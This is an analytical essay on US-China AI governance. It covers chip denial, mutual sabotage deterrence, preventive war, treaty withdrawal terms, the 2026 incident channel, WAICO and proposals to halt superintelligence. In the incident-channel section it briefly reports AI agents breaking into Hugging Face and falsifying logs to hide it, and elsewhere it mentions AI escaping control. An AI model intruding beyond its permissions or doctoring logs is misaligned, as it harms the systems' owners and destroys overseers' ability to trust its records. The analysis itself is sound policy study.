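Denying chips has a further weakness as a punishment for cheating, because a government cannot threaten to cut off chips that it already refuses to sell. The United States would first have to supply China under an agreement and then be ready to stop. The effect would also be slow, because a country that was cut off would keep the chips it already owned. If its compute would otherwise have grown 3.3 times a year, the recent world rate, then six months after losing all new supplies it would still have 55% of the compute it had expected, and after a year 30%. That would hamper a long build-up but would hardly interrupt a secret advance that needed only a few months.

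No country could do the same to the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. China's nearest equivalent is its control over rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chip-making equipment. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping restrictions on exporting them. After Trump and Xi met later that month, Beijing suspended the restrictions for a year, and Washington suspended an export rule of its own. China can evidently make American pressure costly, but the dispute was about trade and did not restrain AI development in either country.

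### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a faster form of pressure called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side holds back because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states would not make an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI because each would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and then bomb data centres or attack targets unrelated to AI.

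Unlike an ordinary effort to get ahead, the threat of attack holds both countries back. Critics doubt each of the four conditions it depends on: that each state can see what its rival is doing, that both know which step would provoke an attack, that the attack would stop the project, and that the fighting would end there.

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the AI inside is writing advertisements or designing its successor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress reliably than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that a state could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. David Abecassis argues that this is circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting work on superintelligence.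 A state would need inspections to know when its rival had gone too far, but the threat it would use to get them already depends on that knowledge.

It is also unclear when to attack. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI improves a little at a time, so a developer could make sure that no single step looked worth a war. Hendrycks suggests attacking when thousands of AIs are doing fully automated AI research, which he expects to take months and be noticeable. Abecassis thinks this is about the last moment anyone could react. He would ban an earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Inspectors could detect these activities much more easily, but the ban would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

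In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney reports a fair argument for vaguer limits. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty makes it more careful. Small attacks could also show a rival where the limit lies before anyone fires a missile. This works if the rival recognises the first attack as a warning, which is far from certain when the attack is covert.

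Past sabotage has mostly delayed projects. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis. AI developers could restore a damaged model from its last saved version or move their work to another site. In exercises Abecassis has attended, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development without stopping it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds two precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany never built a bomb, for several reasons, but North Korea eventually built one.

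A delay might still be enough. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it sets American development back by at least six months, which would erase most of the present American lead. Repeated attacks could perhaps keep two countries roughly level for years. But they would not prevent superintelligence, and Abecassis doubts that the prospect of a delay would deter a government that expected to dominate the world afterwards.

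Escalation is the greatest danger. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who guessed this would ignore China's threat of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better computer security could increase the danger, because if developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, only missiles would remain to back up the threat.

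People who favour mutual sabotage therefore have reason to want AI projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney lists measures this view implies, such as building data centres far from cities and military bases and not pursuing the highest level of computer security. But weak security would also help a third country steal a model. One defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, arguably counts theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft would also give a second government a dangerous system.

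Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then attack effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down, for a combined chance of about 25%. He treats the three as largely independent, though he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation. The combined chance would be 51% if each estimate were 80%, and under 13% if each were 50%, so his figure is mainly useful for showing how many conditions the argument depends on.

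Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer some of these objections in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that if a state let AI design its own successors with little human oversight, even its allies would have reason for alarm, because they too would suffer from a loss of control. They also expect national security agencies to understand the stakes. These arguments make an attack in the last stages more plausible, but they don't make the right moment easier to recognise or the consequences easier to contain.

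Wildeford and Delaney built part of their critique on an earlier RAND essay by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr and Mueller have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the systems that AI depends on more resilient. The proposal draws on the Cold War, when a state that could survive a first strike had less need to shoot first. Resilience would help least if AI let the winner dominate everyone else, but it requires no attack and a state could start on it alone.

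### Preventive war and Taiwan

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Such wars are usually hard to avoid because the rising power cannot convincingly promise to use its future strength gently. Delaney considers whether the United States could build such a promise into its AI, for instance by training it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a replacement without that safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits, and China would also need some way to check that the training had worked.

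In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways such pressures could lead to war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They found that a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI was more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent a monopoly. That makes some sense, since a state that already had AGI would know what it was protecting and might have better weapons, while a state that was behind would be attacking a stronger enemy on the basis of a forecast. If so, the country ahead, currently the United States, may be the more likely attacker.

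The risk also depends on what leaders believe. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, writes that if government advisers persuade leaders that AI will soon be immensely powerful, the leaders may take safety seriously but may also see more reason to go to war. Persuading both governments that superintelligence would be hard to control might help, because it would weaken the belief that the first to build it will win.

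Taiwan connects these dangers because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip there. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes the destruction of chip supply chains among the more extreme forms of sabotage, so a contest between Washington and Beijing could make a third party's factories targets. An attack on them would work much like a worldwide export ban, stopping most of the supply of new chips while leaving existing data centres running. The United States would start with several times as much compute as China.

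This gives Beijing a reason to leave the factories alone, but export controls weaken that reason, because the less China can buy from TSMC, the less it loses if a blockade or invasion stops production. China would also keep its own inferior factories, while American companies would depend on new plants in Arizona and elsewhere that cannot yet replace Taiwan's. None of this shows that China would invade for the sake of AI, since it claimed Taiwan long before anyone made chips there. But AI could make a crisis harder to contain. Delaney observes that Chinese attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish during a war between the two countries over Taiwan.

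### Threatening to resume development

A state could respond to cheating by restarting its own AI development, which would violate no borders and kill nobody directly. As Gan's example showed, this threat deters cheating only if the state making it would rather race than wait. If the example's other figures stay the same, racing remains the better choice for that state until the chance that a race ends in catastrophe exceeds about 53%.

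The governments most eager to sign an agreement based on fear of AI would be those that considered a race most dangerous, so their threats to race in response to a violation would be the least convincing. A limited response might be easier to believe. The injured state could raise its own training limit by one step and offer to lower it again once inspectors confirmed that the violation had ended.

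The credibility of a state's threat to restart also depends on how much control it expects to win. Gan assumes that each side would win half of the control at stake, but a country with far less compute might expect a smaller share. With Gan's other figures, it would restart only if it expected at least a third. This matters most if the United States cheats, because China might conclude that it had already lost and decide not to restart. Growth in China's compute would make its threat more convincing, but it would also give the United States less time to respond to Chinese cheating.

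A pause could slowly destroy a state's ability to restart AI development. Researchers would leave for other work, and owners would sell their chips or use them for something else. To maintain a credible threat to restart, a state would have to keep teams and equipment ready, which its rival might easily mistake for preparation to cheat.

### Offering benefits

Threats alone give a state little reason to join. An agreement could also offer access to chips, a share of what AI produces, or promises of security, and withdraw these from a state that cheated.

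Benefits work best as pressure when the giver can stop them quickly. A chip delivered to a country will run for years whatever its owner does, but the giver can cut off computing time in a supervised data centre abroad, or the use of a foreign company's model over the internet, the same day. For that reason a government may refuse to depend on such services, especially China's, after years of American export controls. Delivering some chips in advance, followed by larger amounts of supervised computing power, might satisfy both sides.

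Sharing the profits of AI would be harder to arrange because most of them belong to companies. A government could tax its companies and use the money to pay other countries to join, as rich members of the Montreal Protocol paid poorer ones to close factories. Such payments suit states with little prospect of building frontier AI, but they would do little to attract a state that expected to gain a decisive advantage by cheating.

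Promises of security address the fear behind much of the race, but governments have good reason to doubt them. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. Nuclear powers depend less on such promises, so an American promise not to use AI against China matters less if China keeps nuclear weapons that can survive an attack, as Fearon expects.

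### Ending limits and leaving

A state will hesitate to accept a limit if it cannot see how the limit would end. Finke distinguishes two situations that an agreement should treat differently: the parties have made advanced AI safe enough to continue, or one of them wants to leave before they have. None of the treaties he surveyed sets criteria for deciding that its work is done and ending it. They mainly specify what happens when a member wants to leave early.

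Finke imagines raising the cap on compute in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions. Good conditions are hard to find because those that are easy to check are often weak evidence of safety. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but accidents with permitted models reveal little about stronger ones, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. They could also require a model to withstand attempts to make it produce harmful material. In one test that Finke cites, people spent 3,000 hours in total trying to do this, and none succeeded on all ten tasks. After the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

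He therefore recommends that states agree on the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A government that regretted signing could easily get out by rejecting every proposal and then refusing the extension, but having a lawful way to leave would also give it less reason to cheat.

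A party could also withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke derives this period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, though the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site allows 12. If a member gave notice on the day building began, its obligations would end just as the outsider could start training. With a longer notice period, the member might still be bound by the agreement while the outsider caught up.

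| Agreement | Notice a member must give before leaving |
|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, New START | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months |
| START, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement, Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years |

Four months is short for diplomacy, at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. It could still be too long, because members might not notice the building work until it was half finished. The outsider would still have to train its model, which would give members some extra time.

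A low cap undermines the calculation more seriously. In three days, a country with 10,000 H100s could reach the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, and it could install that many chips in an existing building. Finke acknowledges that the notice period would have to shrink if the smallest forbidden project became quicker to build.

The four-month notice period also protects the other members. They could announce their own withdrawal as soon as the first state did and be free of the limit at almost the same time, so the first state would gain very little head start if it kept to the limit until its notice ended. Inspectors would need to keep working until then to check that it did, and a government already planning to race might not let them.

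Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. A state might still claim a right to leave, because the law of treaties sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke's example of a likely change is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have.

### A significant state that stays outside

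Suppose the United States and China have agreed to a cap, and a rich country without nuclear weapons refuses to join. It owns 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the world's total. It could exceed a cap of 10^24 operations in seven hours, but a training run a thousand times larger would take more than nine months. It could also build on published open-weight models.

Denying chips would work better against a country outside the agreement that makes no advanced chips than against either of the two great powers, provided both powers took part. Such a country would depend on smugglers to expand its computing power, and the parties would have months to respond before it finished a very large training run. They could also offer it supervised computing power and access to their best permitted models if it joined. Many governments would probably prefer this to an expensive national programme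 under embargo.

If the country went ahead regardless, the members might consider force. Abecassis recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, called in 2023 for signatories of a moratorium to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such an attack would carry less risk of nuclear war than one on China or the United States, but it might only lead the country to continue the work in secret. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret weapons programme.

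A nuclear-armed state outside the agreement could resist much more. Russia has too little compute to win the race, but Delaney suggests that a country unable to compete in AI may have more reason than China to sabotage those that can. Russia would have less to fear from the two leading countries, and so less reason to attack them, if it believed they were keeping to a cap. But if it thought they were cheating together, it might attack even though neither had cheated the other.

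The agreement would be weakest if the United States or China were outside it. All the other states together could not quickly deprive the United States of compute, and China would still have its own chips if it lost access to foreign ones. Sabotaging either country could lead to nuclear war. The other states' best option would be to resume development themselves, which would not protect any of them from losing control of AI. Both countries therefore have to want the agreement for their own reasons, because pressure can at most make leaving less attractive.

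## The agreements and institutions that exist, and the stronger ones proposed

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, but they have not agreed to limit the development that might cause them. Bodies in Shanghai and at the United Nations have many more members but no greater power over frontier AI. Researchers have drafted stronger agreements in some detail, but no government has taken one up.

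### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The White House announced the September 2026 agreement in a fact sheet on Xi's visit to Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of the technology. In the fact sheet, the White House also promised another exchange by November and a separate channel for incidents, and said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's statement called the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term.

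This difference is harmless while the two governments only talk, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty limiting "super intelligence", because the American term covers all kinds of AI.

The fact sheet does not define "incident", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that what each side would have to tell the other is unclear. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An AI that emptied thousands of private bank accounts might therefore count as an incident under Chan's description but not under the American proposal. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research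 from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks that both leaders should be told quickly about any incident involving nuclear command.

If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, the American company would have to notice, tell Washington and explain what the agent did. Washington would have to decide the incident was serious enough to report, and Beijing would have to believe the explanation. Any of these steps could fail. A company may not know what its system has done. When agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

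Beijing could check part of the American account, for instance by seeing whether the intrusion stopped when the company said it had shut the agent down. But a useful warning would also reveal which flaw the agent had used and how capable the model was. Paul Triolo, the consultant who sees such break-ins as a likely trigger, thinks whether the channel survives a crisis depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. He also expects the channel to need its own technical staff.

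A communication channel does not guarantee that the other government will answer. In February 2023, China refused a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would go beyond warnings and could prepare the way for common safety standards. It would also be delicate, since a rival could learn from a good test for dangerous cyber skills which skills its own models lack. A week after Bessent's remarks, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'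 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent presented their understanding on human involvement in military decisions as a major result of the trip. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks. These accounts describe a conversation between the two presidents rather than a dialogue session with officials and an agenda, so it is unclear whether the round promised by November took place. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working.

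The talks did little to change the competition. In the same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

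Some observers think delay suits Beijing. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), believes Xi aimed to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Delay helps a state that is behind in AI if it is catching up, but China also loses time in any talks that leave the chip controls in place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

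### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among them. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of the month, according to Qianlong (2026), and by November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29.

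WAICO is meant to help its members share AI technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and training, and use AI in industry and medicine. Yicai (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry wants it to focus on practical help for developing countries. None of these tasks requires WAICO to inspect data centres or limit training runs, and it has no known means of enforcing its stated aim of making AI safe.

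A Council of all the members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the Council needs two-thirds of its members present and has to seek consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 members voted, a proposal would need 26 votes, so 13 members could block it. Neither Russia nor China would therefore have the kind of veto they have in the UN Security Council, although China will have great influence as the organisation's founder and host.

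The agreement takes effect after only three states ratify it. Magliveras sees a problem in this, because a few early members could make decisions before most signatories have joined. With three members, two would be a quorum and could settle a question between them.

It is doubtful whether the agreement is in force yet. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, before any other country had ratified it, and Vesti.ru (2026) reports that the Russian government accepted it on 18 November. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November both for the agreement's entry into force and for the Russian decree accepting it, so the writer may have confused the two. No third ratification seems to have been announced.

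The Business Times expects WAICO to shape how countries use AI even though it has no formal authority. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models and builds its services around them will find it expensive to change suppliers. This influence could help an agreement on frontier AI if Beijing wanted one, because China could use WAICO to bring in states that distrust Washington. If Beijing did not want one, WAICO would give those states a reason to stay outside an American-led agreement.

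### The United Nations, the summits and the Council of Europe

The UN General Assembly created two broader bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts that assesses the evidence on AI and reports every year. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments are scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can issue binding rules. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

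The panel could be useful even without power over anyone. If two rival governments both trusted its evidence, that evidence could persuade the one less worried about the risk to show restraint. But the United States is hostile to the panel and voted against it, so for now the panel's findings are unlikely to change the American view of the risk.

The United States objects to anything that looks like global rules. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. A deal between Washington and Beijing would avoid part of this objection, but the objection would still apply to inspectors in American data centres.

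Governments have also met at a series of AI summits, whose focus has shifted away from safety. At the first, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain did not invite Russia. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on open and inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused to. A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

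The Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, is the only one of these texts that binds states on how they develop and use AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 and obliges the states that ratify it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). The convention does not cover national defence and allows exceptions for national security, so it would not restrain the projects that rival governments fear most.

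| Body | What it can do | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and channel | Exchange warnings and perhaps testing methods | Takes part | Takes part | Outside |
| WAICO | Share technology, training and research | Outside | Approved by its legislature | Accepted by its government |
| UN panel and dialogue | Assess evidence and hold debates | Voted against the panel's members | Voted for them | Voted for them |
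| AI summits | Issue voluntary declarations | Signed in 2023 and 2026, refused in 2025 | Signed in 2023, 2025 and 2026 | Not invited in 2023 |
| Council of Europe convention | Bind its parties on human rights | Signed in 2024, has not ratified | Outside | Outside |

None of these bodies has both the willing membership of all three countries and the power to impose limits. The UN comes closest on membership, but any of the three could veto a binding Security Council decision.

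### A halt before superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for real limits is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence while people continue to use today's AI. The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they take. The last column below shows how long a run of each size would take on 16 H100s, the largest group of chips the draft would allow outside a monitored site, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

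| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Allowed | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed under monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Over 10^24 operations | Banned | Over 5 years |
| Over 10^23 operations to improve an existing model | Banned | Over 6 months |

A single small group of chips therefore poses little threat under these rules, though given enough time it could break the limit on improving existing models. A hundred such groups working together could reach 10^24 operations in about 18 days, if they lost no time exchanging data over the internet. For this reason, the draft would also ban research that makes the agreement harder to verify, along with research that leads towards superintelligence.

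Countries would have to declare their chips and move them to monitored sites before inspectors could check how they were used. Limits on training would have little effect until the chips had been moved and inspectors were checking their use. A coalition could start with the largest data centres and then move on to smaller ones, which would bring most of the world's compute under monitoring early.

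The research ban would probably be the hardest part to accept. In the United States, a law against publishing certain mathematics would face a First Amendment challenge. Chinese officials could suppress publication more easily, but foreigners would have more trouble telling whether the research had stopped or continued in secret.

The low cap also makes Russia matter more than it does in a race at the frontier. Russia's counted stock of about 6,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 operations in five days if it were all in one place. Russia would still be far from superintelligence, because models already in use took more compute than that. But the members would have to persuade Russia to join or watch it closely, and an exception for Russia would be hard to explain to every other country with a few thousand chips.

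Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, but they argue that governments could carry it out with current technology if they came to fear superintelligence enough.

### A deal in 2029 and a pause in 2035

The AI Futures Project's Plan A has a slower schedule, in which governments make a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. The six years before the pause would give inspectors time to trace old chips, test their sensors and find out how often the alarms are false. Companies and armed forces could keep gaining from better AI until the pause, so governments would give up less at first.

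However, if the world's compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year from 2029 to 2035, it would become about 1,300 times as large, and the delayed pause would have to restrain much more powerful hardware. Growth will probably slow before then because chips and power stations are expensive, but the pause would still be much harder to verify if the deal did nothing to slow growth. The plan fails if dangerous systems arrive before 2035.

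The pause would have to last about five years, but support for it ran out after 19 months in Gan's illustrative test of the plan.

Plan A would also have to survive several changes of leadership in Washington and probably at least one in Beijing. Americans will elect presidents in 2032 and 2036, and Xi would turn 87 in the year of the restart. The nuclear deal with Iran did not outlast one change of American president. Plan A's benefits would therefore have to continue under leaders who had no part in negotiating it.

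### Proposals that ask for less

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes three steps, beginning with outside evaluators, followed by coordination within the industry and then global cooperation. An American company could let evaluators in immediately, without waiting for China. Evaluators who watched a model during training could warn of dangerous abilities months before its release, but their warnings would do little unless somebody had the authority to stop the work.

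American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit their output, which makes it legally difficult for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. A government could grant an exemption, but it would then have to ensure that companies were slowing down for safety and not to raise prices. The Chinese government would also want to know what the evaluators found, since it has no reason to trust a private American promise to go slowly.

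The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a global convention at which states would agree how to govern an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement. The convention would give smaller countries a say in decisions that could affect them as much as they affect the great powers. It would also let governments commit to a meeting before they agree on what to limit.

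Past conferences offer mixed evidence on how quickly such a meeting could work. At Bretton Woods in 1944, forty-four countries agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in three weeks, but British and American officials had been drafting plans for about two years, and most of the other delegations depended on American money. The UN conference that wrote the modern law of the sea took nine years, and the United States then declined to sign. If AI began to improve itself within months, a convention that started without a draft would finish too late.

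Governments could also do safety research together without agreeing to limit AI development. They would need to choose the subject carefully, because some safety research makes AI more useful to its owner. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably, for example, would also make it a better weapon. Research on verification gives away less, since both sides need to trust the result and neither gains much by keeping it secret. American and Chinese engineers could work together on the jointly guarded cluster for repeating samples of a developer's work, which nobody has built yet.

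The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each let the other's scientists bring instruments to a nuclear test on its territory. A treaty they signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The scientists' measurements helped settle how to check the limit, and the treaty took effect in 1990. They succeeded partly because the two governments had already agreed on a limit, which American and Chinese engineers would not have.

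| Proposal | Who must join | What it limits | What needs checking | If Russia stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China first, then other countries with AI chips | Training above 10^24 operations, and related research | Where chips are, what they do, and what researchers work on | Russia could exceed the cap with chips it already has |
| Plan A | At least the United States and China | Frontier progress from 2035 to 2040 | Secret advances during the pause | Little danger while sanctions keep it short of chips |
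| Amodei's three steps | Leading companies, later governments | The pace of development, with no fixed cap | Models inside the companies | No effect on the first two steps |
| MacAskill's convention | As many states as possible | Whatever the states agree | Depends on the terms | The rules could still cover all the leading developers |
| Joint safety research | Any two governments | Nothing | Whether shared work leaks secrets | No effect |

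Governments could adopt the proposals one after another. Outside evaluators and joint research would produce some of the tools and trust that a cap needs, and would be worth having even without one. But they would not slow a government determined to win, so anyone who expects dangerous AI within a year or two has reason to consider them inadequate.

### How much further the talks could go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. According to VOA, he still sees value in talking because it could help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University likewise calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit".

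Events since September mostly support McGuire. The November meeting produced a general promise on military decisions but nothing that slowed either country's AI development. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips. But Trump, who in September was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, announced in November that he and Xi would develop some jointly.

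A serious accident might change the two governments' positions faster than diplomacy has. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union admitted the accident only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents whose effects may cross borders. Agreement was easier because radiation threatened everyone and nobody thought the Soviet Union had caused the explosion on purpose.

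An AI accident could easily look deliberate. If an American AI agent shut down hospitals in Shanghai, Chinese officials might take Washington's apology for a cover story, and the incident would damage the talks it was supposed to encourage. A Chinese balloon over the United States had this effect in 2023, when the American secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing because of it. A disaster within one country, caused by a system its own developers had lost control of, would be much more likely to persuade both governments that they faced the same danger.

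Even a frightening incident may produce only a modest agreement. The convention adopted after Chernobyl made states report accidents but placed no limits on reactors. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to more. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline the following June, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and each side could detect most forbidden explosions from outside the other's territory, so the leaders had a treaty ready to sign when the crisis made them want one. Governments have no comparable text on AI, and no tested way to show that a data centre has stopped training.
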